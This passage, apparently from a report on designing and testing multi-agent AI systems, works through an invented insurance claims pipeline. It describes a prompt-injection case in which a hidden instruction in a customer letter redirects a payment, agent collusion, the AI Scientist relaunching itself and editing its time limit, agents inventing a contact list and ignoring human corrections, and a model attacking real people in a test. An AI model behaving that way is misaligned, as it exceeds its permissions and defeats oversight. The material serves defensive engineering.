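*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, sorts failures by the agents' goals and by whether anyone wants them to cooperate. In *miscoordination*, agents with the same goal fail to cooperate, as in the threshold model, and this can happen inside one company.

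*Conflict* means that agents with different goals fail to cooperate. It can arise even inside one company, because companies give their agents different targets. Reid and colleagues describe a hypothetical retailer where one agent must keep products available and another must avoid tying up cash in stock. The cash agent delays orders, so the stock agent marks every order as critical. The cash agent then requires approval for orders over $10,000, and the stock agent splits its orders into purchases of $9,999. Both agents meet their targets, but the company loses its bulk discounts. Some other forms of conflict, such as military confrontation, do not apply to a single company's claims department.

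*Collusion* means that agents cooperate where people want them to compete or act independently. The standard example is rival firms' agents keeping prices high, but Hammond and colleagues also list collusion as a problem for safety schemes that set AI systems against one another. The insurer would face a version of this if its fraud-check agent began helping the assessment agent get claims through instead of checking them.

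Hammond and colleagues add seven risk factors that make these failures more likely. The table gives an invented example of each for the insurer.

| Risk factor | What it means | How it could arise at the insurer |
|---|---|---|
| Information asymmetries | Some agents have information that others lack. | The fraud-check agent knows why it held a claim, but the orchestrator sees only that the claim is not moving. |
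| Network effects | A small change to an agent or a connection changes how the whole group behaves. | A new shared notes file carries one agent's mistake to all the others. |
| Selection pressures | The way people train and choose agents favours unwanted behaviour. | Managers keep whichever version closes the most claims, and that version is the hastiest. |
| Destabilising dynamics | Agents that adapt to one another create feedback loops. | The assessment agent uses recent payouts as a guide, so a run of high payouts raises the next ones. |
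| Commitment and trust | Agents can't make promises that others have reason to believe. | The orchestrator can't rely on a payment agent's promise to leave money for an urgent claim. |
| Emergent agency | The group has abilities or goals that no member has alone. | One agent can change a customer's bank details and another can send money, so together they can redirect a payment. |
| Multi-agent security | Connections between agents create new openings for attackers. | The intake agent copies an instruction hidden in a customer's letter into the claim record, and other agents follow it. |

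All seven factors can arise inside one company, though commitment and trust should be the easiest to handle there. The insurer can reserve the money for urgent claims itself, so it doesn't need its payment agents to keep promises. Hammond and colleagues say the factors overlap and may not cover everything, so they work better as prompts for a review than as a checklist.

### What goes wrong in recorded runs

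The lists described so far rest mostly on theory, laboratory research and invented examples, and Reid and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that there was little data on real failures. For *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025), Cemri, Pan and colleagues instead used traces, each of which is the recorded sequence of messages, tool calls and results in one run of a system. Six experts read 150 traces and developed a list of 14 failure modes in three classes.

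The researchers used Cohen's kappa to measure how consistently three annotators applied the list. Kappa is (*p<sub>o</sub>* − *p<sub>e</sub>*) / (1 − *p<sub>e</sub>*), where *p<sub>o</sub>* is the observed rate of agreement and *p<sub>e</sub>* is the rate expected by chance. The annotators reached 0.88, which would mean agreement on 94% of decisions if chance alone produced 50% agreement. A language model then labelled 1,642 traces from seven multi-agent frameworks, with a kappa of 0.77 against the human labels.

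| Class | Share of failures | Most common failures in the class |
|---|---|---|
| System design | 44.2% | Repeating steps (15.7%), not recognising when to stop (12.4%), disobeying the task instructions (11.8%) |
| Misalignment between agents | 32.35% | Acting against its own stated reasoning (13.2%), drifting off the task (7.4%), failing to ask for clarification (6.8%) |
| Verification | 23.5% | Checking incorrectly (9.1%), checking too little or not at all (8.2%), stopping too early (6.2%) |

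The second class makes up about a third of failures, but despite its name it includes some that a single agent can produce, such as drifting off its task or acting against its own reasoning. Failing to ask for clarification, withholding information and ignoring another agent's input are closer to the hazards on the insurer's drawing, and together they make up only about a tenth of all failures. That could be an underestimate, because the labels describe what went wrong without establishing the cause. An agent that repeats a step, for example, may do so because another agent gave it a poor instruction.

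Cemri and colleagues used models that are now old, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7. Sebin, Jha and colleagues (2026), in *IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why Enterprise Agents Fail Using IT-Bench*, applied the same list of 14 failure modes to 310 traces of newer models diagnosing faults in computer systems. Failed runs contained an average of 2.6 different failure modes with Gemini-3-Flash, 4.7 with Kimi-K2 and 5.3 with GPT-OSS-120B. Each run used a single agent with tools, so the study provides little evidence about teams, but it confirms that many of the failures can occur without one.

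Sebin and colleagues found that incorrect verification was the strongest predictor of failure. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) reports incorrect verification in 66%, 83% and 94% of the failed runs of three newer models, and in 14%, 43% and 50% of their successful runs. Since many runs succeeded despite a bad check, incorrect verification is a warning sign, not proof of failure. Sebin and colleagues recommend requiring evidence from outside the model before a task can end. The insurer's orchestrator should therefore close a claim only when the bank confirms the payment, not when the payment agent reports it.

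The mix of failures also changes with how agents communicate. In Cemri and colleagues' data, ignoring another agent's input accounted for only 1.9% of failures. But *Ask Your Advisor* (2026), which studies agents that can consult a stronger model, found that ignored input and incorrect verification were the dominant errors. Ignored input was a particular problem on software-repair tasks when something other than the agent chose the time to consult, and was much less common on another set of tasks. The insurer therefore can't assume that percentages from published studies apply to its own agents.

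The list also has gaps, and Cemri and colleagues don't claim it is complete. *MAADBench* (2026), a benchmark for detecting anomalies in multi-agent systems, adds two classes. One covers limits in a single agent's ability, such as arithmetic errors. The other covers errors an agent inherits from an earlier step, which is how a mistake by the intake agent would reach the assessment agent.

### A contact list that did not exist

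A public experiment in 2025 shows how several kinds of fault can combine. In the AI Village, run by AI Digest, agents had their own computers and a group chat that people could visit. Four of them were trying to write a story and hold an event for 100 people to celebrate it. According to AI Digest's *Season 2 Recap*, the agent running on OpenAI's o3 invented a mailing list of 93 people and told the agent running on Claude Sonnet 3.7 to look it up. Sonnet treated this as an instruction to create a file and made an empty one, named as an export of the 93-person list.

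All four agents then spent four days trying to recover the contacts. Several people told them repeatedly that the list had never existed, but they kept searching. One agent eventually tried to rebuild the list from its own mailbox and ended up with the agents themselves and the project's helpdesk.

The four questions would catch the start of this failure, when the first message was wrong and the agent that received it misread it. The empty file then gave the other agents an apparent reason to believe the list was real. AI Digest also observed that the agents tended to accept claims that o3 had invented and write them into their memories, where a false statement could outlast the conversation.

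The episode also shows that telling agents about a mistake isn't a reliable safeguard, because the people's corrections were accurate and the agents still carried on. An automatic check would have done better. Whenever an agent mentions a file, the software around it could check whether the file exists, who created it and whether it is empty. If the insurer's orchestrator told the assessment agent to use a storm price list that nobody had written, this check would stop the task before other agents went looking for the list.

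Newer models have since overtaken those used by the agents in the 2025 experiment. AI Digest's *Village Echoes* describes later agents preparing an event in mid-2026 that had more than 50 sign-ups, compared with the 23 people who attended the first event. That suggests the later agents were better organisers, but not necessarily quicker to abandon a false belief.

### Hazards that nobody can list in advance

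Asking questions about each link works best when the developer knows what the agents can do. An ordinary payment program has a fixed set of functions, but an agent that can write and run code may take actions its developer never considered.

Reid and colleagues cite the AI Scientist, a system that runs its own research experiments. In one run, it wrote code that kept relaunching the system until a person intervened. In another, it saved its work so often that it used nearly a terabyte of storage. When some experiments ran over their time limit, it tried to change the limit instead of making them faster. A diagram of its communication channels would not have revealed these failures. Reid and colleagues conclude that such failures are often easier to spot in testing than to anticipate during design.

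The links can change too. With four payment agents, the insurer has eight agents and 28 possible pairs. If the orchestrator starts a fifth payment agent after a storm, there are 36 possible pairs. Any agent that can create a shared file can also create a connection that isn't on the drawing.

A developer with a complete set of links can still miss a failure that needs several causes. When the system holds and then closes honest claims, every message may be correct, on time and properly understood, so the developer would have to follow a claim from start to finish to find the problem. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) allows several labels for one failed run because causes can interact in this way.

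A longer standard list wouldn't solve the problem, because different systems fail in different ways. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) found that when each agent keeps its own context, some of Cemri and colleagues' failure modes, such as losing the conversation history, don't arise, while failures missing from their list appear. *Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them* (2026) generates a separate list for each system and rejects the idea that there is one true list. Its method produced 13 failure types linked to agents' roles for a system with specialised agents, but none for a simpler system with a solver and a verifier.

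The insurer should therefore date its hazard analysis and repeat the relevant parts whenever it changes a model, a tool or an instruction. It can also make the analysis more complete by giving agents fewer ways to act. If a payment agent can only give a program the number of an approved claim to pay, the developer can list everything the agent can do with the money. The intake agent's inputs are harder to list, because customers can send it anything.

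## Design limits on errors and on authority

Once the insurer has found the hazards, it can design the system so that mistakes don't spread far and no agent has more authority than its job requires. Mistakes and excessive authority need different safeguards. A second opinion may catch a wrong amount, but it won't stop a payment agent that can send money to any account. A payment limit caps how much that agent can send, but wrong amounts below the limit still go through.

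### How errors build up along a chain

Suppose a claim goes through five steps, each of which is right 95% of the time. If the errors are independent, the chance that all five steps are right is 0.95<sup>5</sup>, or 77%. Almost a quarter of claims would contain a mistake, even though every agent would do well when tested alone. If a check after each step catches and corrects 80% of errors, the error rate per step falls from 5% to 1%, and the chance that all five are right rises to 0.99<sup>5</sup>, or 95%.

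This assumes that the checks never change a correct result. If they wrongly change 1% of correct results, the figure drops to 91%. A single check at the end that corrects 80% of the flawed claims would also reach 95%. But an 80% success rate is less likely for that check, because it would have to spot mistakes from any of the five steps. Later agents would also have already built on the error.

Real agents may correct far less than 80% of errors. Barrak (2025), in *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines*, tested chains of three agents on 673 multiple-choice questions about logic, code and exam subjects. A planner proposed an answer, an executor worked through the question with that answer in view, and a critic reviewed the result. Barrak reports that executors and critics repaired errors in 1.3% to 10% of cases, but these appear to be shares of all cases,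 including those with nothing to repair, so the paper's other results give a better estimate. Across eight combinations of models, the planners were wrong in 901 of 5,384 cases and about 690 final answers were wrong, which means the later agents reduced errors by a net 23%. If the insurer's checks did no better, its five-step chain would be fully right 82% of the time. Barrak's models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may correct more.

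### A fixed form for each handoff

A structured handoff replaces free text with a form that has required fields. An ordinary program checks the sending agent's output against the form and either passes it on or sends it back. Reid and colleagues consider structured handoffs one of the most valuable technical investments a developer can make.

Suppose a customer writes on 14 March that a burst pipe has ruined her kitchen floor. She encloses a repair quote for €2,300 but doesn't mention when the pipe burst. In a free-text handoff, the intake agent might write "burst pipe, kitchen floor, €2,300, letter of 14 March". The assessment agent could mistake 14 March for the date of the damage and refuse the claim, because the policy ended on 10 March. In a structured handoff, the date of damage is a required field. The intake agent leaves it empty, so the program holds the record back and the orchestrator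 asks the customer for the date. She replies that the pipe burst on 6 March, so the claim is valid.

The program can check that a field has an entry of the right type, but not that the entry is true. A model that has to fill in every field may make up a date if it doesn't know the real one. The form should therefore accept "unknown" as an answer that stops the claim. The form will also lose any information it has no field for, such as a remark that the upstairs neighbour caused the leak. A notes field would keep the remark, but would bring back the free text that the form was meant to replace.

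In Barrak's experiment, a chain of three Claude agents got 61% of the programming questions right with simple handoffs and 98% with structured ones. The structured version also validated each agent's output, so the handoff format alone may not explain the gain. Most improvements were much smaller, and in 5 of 24 comparisons accuracy fell, by up to 2.3 percentage points. Barrak suggests that strict handoffs can leave later agents too little freedom.

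### Checking the result against the original claim

If a customer claims for a floor and a cooker but the intake agent records only the floor, the insurer will underpay even if every later agent does its part perfectly. To catch this, a final check must run before payment and test whether the proposed decision deals with everything the customer asked for. The check must use the customer's original documents, because the intake agent's record omits the cooker.

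A model that does this checking can share the weaknesses of the agents it checks. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used some models to judge others' answers. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it accepted wrong answers it would also have given. The effect was often stronger for models from the same company. An ordinary program is the safer checker where a fixed rule is enough, such as a rule that the payment must equal the sum of the approved items.

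### Why extra opinions help less than they seem to

Another way to reduce errors is to have several agents decide the same question and take the majority answer. Suppose three agents each decide whether a policy covers a claim, and each is wrong 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least two are wrong is 3 × 0.1<sup>2</sup> × 0.9 + 0.1<sup>3</sup>, or 2.8%.

Suppose that 60% of each agent's errors come from a shared cause, such as a policy clause that all three misread. All three are then wrong together on 6% of claims. Each agent's total error rate is still 10%, so it is wrong on about 4.3% of the remaining claims, and the majority is wrong on about 0.5% of them. The vote therefore fails on about 6.5% of all claims, more than twice as often as with independent errors. Adding more agents with the same shared cause of error can't bring this figure below 6%.

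Kim, Garg and colleagues compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions and found that when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Random choice among the three wrong options would have given 33%. On a second set of questions, most of which had ten options, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

These rates don't measure how often two models fail on the same question. If two models are each wrong on 100 of 1,000 questions and fail independently, they will both be wrong on about 10. An agreement rate of 60% means they give the same wrong answer on 6 of those 10, but the rate could also be 60% if they were both wrong on 50 questions. In a yes-or-no decision, two wrong voters always agree, so the rate would be 100% whether or not their errors were independent. The insurer therefore can't use the published 60% in the voting calculation.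 It has to run its own agents on claims with known answers and count how often the majority is wrong.

Using different models helps only to a degree. Kim, Garg and colleagues found that models made more similar errors when they shared a company or an underlying design, but that accurate models also did so even when they shared neither. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of legal questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 was right, but the vote could not identify which one.

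Letting the agents discuss their answers can make matters worse. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, gives a simple model of this. Let *a* be the chance that a wrong agent becomes right during a round of discussion, and *b* the chance that a right agent becomes wrong. Discussion then lowers accuracy whenever the agents start above

*p*\* = *a* / (*a* + *b*)

With *a* = 30% and *b* = 10%, the threshold is 75%. The accuracy of agents that are right 90% of the time would fall to 84% after one round, because there are many more right answers to spoil than wrong ones to correct. The model assumes that *a* and *b* don't depend on how many other agents disagree, which is unlikely to be exactly true.

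*Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026) tested discussion among agents using 23 openly available models. Discussion corrected wrong answers about twice as often as it made correct answers wrong, but a vote among independent answers did at least as well for the same budget. If the insurer wants several opinions, it should collect all of them before any agent sees another's answer.

### Limiting what each agent may do

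Even a system that rarely makes mistakes needs limits on authority, since a single wrong payment can be expensive. Under least privilege, the intake agent can read the customer's documents and create a claim record, but it can't approve or pay anything. The assessment agent can read the record and the policy and propose an amount. These limits hold only if every action passes through a program the agent can't bypass. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) takes this requirement from long-standing computer security practice. Giving an agent no payment tool is a much stronger limit than instructing it not to make payments.

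Least privilege fails when the list of permissions is wrong or out of date, for example when somebody gives the assessment agent access to bank details for a test and nobody removes it afterwards.

When one agent delegates to another, it should grant narrower permissions than its own. For example, if the orchestrator is authorised to make €20,000 of storm payments today, it could permit a payment agent to pay up to €400 on one claim, to the account on file, within ten minutes. The payment agent receives this permission as a token, a digitally signed record of what its holder may do.

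*AgentCap* (2026) describes how software can check such a chain of permissions. The software starts with the payment agent's token and works back to the original grant. At each delegation, it verifies the signature and confirms that the new permission lies within the previous one and hasn't been revoked. If any check fails, the whole chain is invalid, even if earlier checks succeeded. The system rejects any request for wider authority as invalid, without considering whether to approve it.

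Narrowing stops a payment agent from turning €400 into €4,000, but it doesn't establish that €400 was right. *CAPMAS* (2026), which proposes a similar system, acknowledges that tokens can't show which permissions a task needs. If the orchestrator grants too much, every signature will still be valid. A second weakness is that the orchestrator must hold broad payment authority, although it never makes a payment itself, because permissions can only shrink as they are passed on. The insurer could avoid this by having the claims software issue a permission for the exact approved amount directly to the payment agent.

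*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) finds that recent proposals agree on narrowing permissions at each delegation, but describes this as an intuition that a few early sources share. The insurer would be adopting a sensible design with little evidence of how it performs in large systems.

A permission can also go out of date while the agent is working. Suppose the orchestrator grants permission to pay at 10:00, the fraud-check agent puts a hold on the claim at 10:04, and the payment agent acts at 10:06. If the software checks authority only at the start, the payment agent pays the claim despite the hold. Fresh authorisation means checking again at each sensitive action. The check and the payment have to form a single operation, or a hold could arrive between them. With this design, no payments go out when the authorising program is down. The insurer may then be tempted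 to accept old permissions until the program recovers, which would remove the protection.

Running agents in isolation limits the damage if their permissions are wrong or they run unexpected code. The intake agent opens each customer's files in a separate computing environment, with no access to the bank connection or other customers' files. Reid and colleagues also describe giving agents placeholders instead of real data. A payment agent would work with "account on file for claim 4471", and a trusted program would insert the account number after checking that the agent may use it. Isolation offers little protection against harmful text that an agent is allowed to pass on, such as a hidden instruction that the intake agent copies into the claim record.

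### When an agent asks another to use its rights

An agent that lacks the right to do something may still get it done by asking an agent that has that right. Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem. Suppose a fraudster sends a letter containing a hidden instruction to send €390 to a new account. The intake agent can't make payments, so it tells a payment agent that claim 4471 has been approved and gives the amount and the new account number. The payment agent has the right to pay, the amount is under its limit and the reserve holds enough money. The payment goes through because the software checked which agent was paying but not who had authorised the payment.

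Reid and colleagues consider language models especially prone to this because training generally doesn't teach them to question the authority behind an instruction. They advise developers never to treat another agent's output as proof of authorisation.

*CAPMAS* proposes that an action may use only permissions that every agent in the chain of delegation holds. The payment agent can pay, but the intake agent can only read documents and create records, so the software refuses a payment that the intake agent requests. This works only if the request carries a reliable record of where it came from. If the payment agent submits the payment as its own request, the chain appears to begin with an agent that is permitted to pay.

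The insurer can close that gap by tying each payment to an approval instead of a message. The payment agent may submit only a claim number. The payment program checks whether someone with the right to approve the claim has done so, how much they approved, which account is on file and whether there is a hold. It finds no approval for claim 4471 and pays nothing, whatever the intake agent wrote. The fraudster would then have to deceive the assessment agent into approving a false claim or get the account on file changed. If the assessment agent approves the false claim, all the permissions are in order but the decision is wrong, so only the safeguards against errors can help.

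### Whether several agents are worth having

All these safeguards cost money and take time, and a single-agent system would not need many of them. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared one agent with four kinds of team in 260 configurations, giving each the same computing budget. In independent teams, the agents worked separately and a final step joined their outputs without comparing them. The other three kinds had an orchestrator, discussion between agents, or both. The table gives the percentage change in each team's success rate relative to the single agent's, so +80.8% in financial analysis means a rise from 34.9% to 63.1%.

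| Task | Single agent's success rate | Independent | Orchestrator | Discussion | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% | +80.8% | +74.5% | +73.1% |
| Workplace tasks | 62.9% | −11% | −1.2% | +5.6% | −1.2% |
| Software repair | 52.2% | −14.9% | −3.1% | −5.4% | −2.1% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | −70.0% | −50.3% | −41.5% | −39.1% |

Across all six task types in the study, the average change was −0.3%. Teams did well in financial analysis because agents could research filings, news and operations separately. In planning, each step depended on the one before, and the teams used up their budget on messages. Adding agents generally helped little or not at all once a single agent succeeded more than about 45% of the time. Teams needed 1.6 to 6.2 times as many tokens as a single agent to reach the same performance.

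The study's error amplification figures, 17.2 times for independent teams and 4.4 times for teams with an orchestrator, estimate the extra work that coordination failures caused. Independent teams failed 63% of tasks and single agents 53%, a ratio of only about 1.2. An orchestrator may well limit errors, but the insurer shouldn't expect it to cut wrong decisions by three-quarters.

Other comparisons also give little support for using teams by default. *Do More Agents Help?* (Fu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared six team designs with a single agent on ten benchmarks, using the same older model, GPT-4.1, throughout. One team beat the single agent by 3 percentage points, while the other five trailed it by 1.7 to 8.8 points. In a sample of 371 maths problems, one of those five turned 36 right answers into wrong ones and only 6 wrong answers into right ones. Yet on a separate set of research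 tasks that required tools, another of the five solved 46.7% in a single run, compared with 37.6% for the single agent.

Many reported gains come from comparing a team with one attempt by one agent. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi examined nine studies and found 123 results in which a team beat a single attempt. In 53 of them, the advantage disappeared when the single agent could make several attempts. Against single agents with several attempts or a similar budget, teams were on average 4.2 percentage points less accurate. *PACE* also includes a proof that if every agent has the same information, messages between them can't add any. Discussion then only adds computation, which a single agent could use too. By this argument, the insurer's fraud-check agent is more useful if it can consult past claims that the assessment agent doesn't see.

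*The More the Better?* (Liu, 2026) reports the experiment closest to claims work, which used 300 computer-generated credit memos. One agent checked each memo against six requirements, such as whether it stated the applicant's income consistently. In a team of three agents running the same model, each agent checked two of the requirements. Liu also ran the single agent three times and either took the majority result or flagged a problem if any run found one. The results for Claude Haiku 5.5, one of four models tested, are typical of the trade-off.

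| Arrangement | Defects caught | False alarms | Tokens compared with one agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 82.5% | 1.3% | 1.0 |
| Team of three | 87.7% | 2.5% | 2.2 |
| One agent, majority of three runs | 84.3% | 0.3% | 3.0 |
| One agent, any of three runs | 92.9% | 2.9% | 3.0 |

The team caught more defects than the single agent but also raised more false alarms, which matter more when defects are rare. If only 2% of the checks involved a real defect, about 56% of the single agent's flags would be right, compared with 42% of the team's. Liu estimated the total harm from errors at that defect rate, treating a missed defect as anywhere from 1 to 200 times as bad as a false alarm, and the team never had the lowest total. The memos were short and artificial, and some of the team's false alarms pointed to real defects that belonged to another agent's requirements, so Liu probably overstates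 the team's disadvantage.

The insurer can settle the question for its own work by running the current single agent and the proposed team on the same tasks, as *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends. The book recommends adopting the team only if it meets the requirements for both success and cost.

Safety is another reason to divide the work. A single agent that reads letters from strangers and sends out money is dangerous even if it is more accurate than a team. Xian, Gabison and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles*, note that concentrating abilities in one agent can make safety problems worse, and that access to many tools makes it more likely to call one that doesn't exist. But one agent could read and assess the claim while an ordinary program pays it, so separating these tasks doesn't require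 two agents.

### Do tight limits defeat the purpose?

Companies use agents because they can deal with situations nobody planned for. An agent that may only fill in a form and submit a claim number can do little of this, and the insurer might as well use a fixed workflow with a language model at one or two steps. Reid and colleagues advise considering a workflow first, and acknowledge that agents constrained tightly enough for a traditional risk assessment tend to be limited to narrow, procedural tasks.

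Limits on information can also cause errors. Liu examined the false alarms of another team, which used Claude Sonnet 5.5. Most came from an agent that flagged a housing allowance as inconsistent income because it had no information that another requirement covered the allowance. Giving each agent the requirements the others were checking reduced false alarms from 1.3% to 0.3%. Strict least privilege would have withheld that information as unnecessary.

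The objection is weaker against limits on actions. The intake agent can search by surname, try another spelling or ask the customer for a photograph without being able to move any money. The insurer can let agents choose how they investigate a claim but strictly limit what they can change, and withhold information only where it is private or would help an attacker. It also needs a way to handle exceptions. If a customer's bank account has closed, a payment agent could ask staff to authorise a different account for that one claim. If 2% of 1,000 daily claims need an exception, staff receive 20 requests a day, which they can consider properly. At 30%, they would receive 300, and the insurer would have to widen the limits or accept that the job still needs people.

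The insurer would lose little flexibility by using a program for the payment step. The amount, account and approval are already fixed when a payment agent starts work, so a program could do nearly all of the work and leave rejected transfers and closed accounts to an agent or a person. If the insurer keeps its payment agents, it should be able to name the cases in which they do better than the program.

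## Testing the whole system before release

The insurer now has structured handoffs, narrow permissions and a program that guards the reserve. It has to find out whether these safeguards work together before real customers depend on them. Testing each agent alone can't show this, however good the results, because the tester supplies the agent's inputs. In use, those inputs come from the other agents and can contain their mistakes.

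### The same agents in a different order

Changing only the order in which agents work can change a system's decisions. In an experiment reported in *Position* (Bajaj, Singh and colleagues, 2026), four agents decided on 5,760 invented loan applications. The agents played a regulator, a data scientist, a risk manager and a consumer advocate. Each one read the opinions of those before it, and the last made the decision. The researchers ran all 24 possible orders with the same model, instructions and applications, so tests of each agent alone would have given identical results for all 24 systems. With a small model of 3 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), the system approved between 36.4% and 95.4% of applications, depending on the order. With a model of 70 billion parameters, the range was 71.5% to 93.2%, although elsewhere the paper puts it at only 14 percentage points.

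Bajaj and colleagues conclude that safety depends on how agents are connected, not on the size or alignment of the model. Their experiments support the first claim much better than the second, because model size clearly affected the results. The effect of order was almost two-thirds smaller with the larger model. When the agents instead gave independent opinions to a judge, the small model approved 95% of applicants with low credit scores and 100% of those with high scores, which makes the system useless to a lender. The large model approved 75% and 90%, respectively. The researchers never varied how well aligned the agents were, so they can't say whether connections matter more than alignment.

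The study's strongest evidence against relying on larger models is that later agents corrected about 20% of earlier agents' errors with the small model, but under 0.1% with the large ones. However, the applications were artificial and the models date from 2024.

Bajaj and colleagues want developers to test every system under many arrangements before release. Four agents in a line can be arranged in 24 orders, but six can be arranged in 720 and eight in 40,320. The insurer can limit its tests to the orders it might really use, such as fraud checks before or after assessment, and test again if it changes the order.

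### What a system-level test contains

A system-level test runs all the agents together, in the configuration the insurer will release. Reid and colleagues warn that a reworded instruction or an extra tool effectively creates a different agent. They suggest rewording instructions without changing their meaning to see whether the system's behaviour changes.

The agents need a controlled test environment. At the insurer, this means a copy of the claims database, a simulated bank that sometimes rejects payments, and invented customers who answer questions. The message channels, permission checks and stop controls should be the real ones, because they are being tested too. The environment must also have no connection to outside systems. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes a cybersecurity test at the UK AI Security Institute (UK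 AISI), a government research body, in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test.

Testing insurance claims one at a time is not enough, because an agent's behaviour depends on the messages and notes it has already received. A single test run might therefore cover the week after a storm, with thousands of claims, a growing file of shared notes and a new reserve each morning.

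The tester then needs measures for the whole system, such as money paid wrongly, honest claims refused, days on which payments exceeded the reserve, and claims that never finished. Scores for single agents can improve while these measures get worse, as happened when all four payment agents sped up and the bank rejected everything.

The last part is a stopping rule, which states what ends a run early, such as an agent reaching a real bank account, and how many runs the insurer will do in total. Testers should set that number beforehand, because if they stop as soon as the results look good, those results may be due to chance.

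### From simulation to limited release

Reid and colleagues recommend four stages of testing, each exposing the organisation to more potential harm than the last. Results should agree across stages, and the developer should investigate any discrepancy before moving on. The table applies the stages to the insurer, with invented conditions for moving on.

| Stage | What the insurer does | What it must show before the next stage |
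|---|---|---|
| Simulation and probing | Runs simplified claims with a simulated bank | Payments never exceed the reserve, and small changes in wording or timing don't change the results much. |
| Sandboxed testing | Runs the full system on copies of last year's claims, with no outside connections | Decisions match those of experienced assessors within limits set beforehand, and deliberate faults don't lead to wrong payments. |
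| Pilot | Handles real claims of up to €400 from one region, with a person confirming every payment at first | The error rate fits the sandbox results, and stays there when staff confirm only a sample. |
| Full release with monitoring | Handles all household claims | There is no further stage. The insurer watches for known failures and looks for new ones. |

Close supervision during the pilot may hide coordination problems that appear only when people supervise less, so the insurer reduces the number of confirmations before the pilot ends.

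Simulations tend to be short, the invented customers write more clearly than real ones, and the agents may have fewer tools to choose from. Reid and colleagues suggest allowing for these gaps by multiplying the simulated failure rate by a safety factor, which should be larger for complex environments. If 0.2% of claims go wrong in the sandbox, a factor of five means planning for 1%. There is no standard value, so the factor is an informed guess until the pilot. If 3% of pilot claims go wrong, the guess was too low and the insurer has to find out what the sandbox lacked.

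### Injecting faults

Engineers cause faults deliberately because waiting for them to occur by chance would take too long. *ReliabilityBench* (2026), a set of tests for agents that use tools, traces the practice to Netflix, whose engineers introduced failures into working services to see whether the rest of the system would keep working. The tester should write down the right response before each trial. For example, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that an orchestrator retry a silent agent and then escalate the problem, and that it reassign the task of an agent that crashes.

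The table shows four faults for the insurer, with three ways the system might respond.

| Fault | Recovers | Contains | Amplifies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing agent: the fraud-check agent stops answering. | The orchestrator restarts it, and the claim gets the right decision. | Claims wait, and staff receive an alert. | The orchestrator treats silence as "no fraud found" and approves every waiting claim. |
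| Corrupted result: an approved amount of €900 becomes €9,000. | A program finds that the approved items don't add up to €9,000 and gets the correct figure. | The claim stops for a person to review. | The insurer pays €9,000, and the assessment agent uses that payout as a guide for later claims. |
| Delayed reply: the bank's confirmation is ten minutes late. | The payment agent looks up the payment number and finds that the money has gone. | The claim stays marked "unconfirmed" until someone checks. | The orchestrator starts more payment agents, whose requests slow the bank connection further. |
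| Contradictory tools: the policy database shows a valid policy, but the billing system shows that it lapsed. | The assessment agent finds the customer's last payment and establishes which record is out of date. | The agent reports the conflict and leaves the decision to a person. | The agent picks the wrong record and copies it into the shared notes, which affects the customer's other claims. |

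To score a fault, the tester runs each claim twice from the same starting point, with and without the fault, and repeats the pair several times because agents don't always act the same way. Only pairs in which the clean run succeeds should count, since otherwise the score would include failures that would have happened without the fault. The system recovers if the claim still ends correctly. It contains the fault if the claim stops, somebody gets an alert and nobody receives a wrong decision. It amplifies the fault if more claims go wrong than the fault touched directly. A single wrong payment that doesn't spread needs its own category, "passed on", because it might otherwise be counted as contained.

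The insurer should report these categories separately. In 200 trials of one fault, the system might recover 170 times, contain the fault 24 times, pass it on as one wrong claim 4 times, and amplify it twice, producing 30 wrong claims each time. That makes 64 wrong claims, or about one for every three faults, but 60 of them come from the two amplified trials, which deserve most of the engineers' attention.

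Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Messages Go Wrong*, injected faults into messages between agents in more than 29,000 runs of 100 tasks, including web shopping, software repair and office work. Of the 15,882 faults that reached their target, 80.2% ended in failure. That rate overstates how often the answer was wrong, because some runs with correct answers counted as failures for lack of supporting evidence.

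Some faults were much harder to notice than others. Among failures with complete records, 20.7% gave no immediate sign that anything was wrong. That rose to 76.2% when part of a message was missing, and fell to zero when the message carrying the evidence to a later agent never arrived. An agent can carry on with half a claim record, but it has to stop or ask again if it receives nothing. *AgentCheck* (2026) found a similar pattern in single agents, which passed about nine in ten tests in which a tool failed outright but only about half of those in which it returned poor data. The insurer should therefore devote more of its trials to plausible but wrong or incomplete results than to crashes.

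Zhou and colleagues also compared three ways of connecting the agents. With faults present, a simple chain and a supervisor with a worker each succeeded about 3% of the time, while a chain with a second, direct path from the worker to the deciding agent succeeded 53.0% of the time. On the same set of faulted tasks, switching to the two-path arrangement fixed 19.3% to 27.0% of failures, while switching models fixed at most 4.5%. This supports Bajaj and colleagues' emphasis on connections more strongly than their own loan experiment does, though no model could be expected to recover evidence that never reached it. The second path helps only when the fault doesn't affect both paths. The insurer already has a second path, because its final check reads the customer's original documents instead of the intake agent's record.

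Tools for this work are still basic. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) presents software that can inject faults between agents, into model calls and into tool calls, but users have to compare the clean and faulty runs themselves.

### How many clean runs are enough

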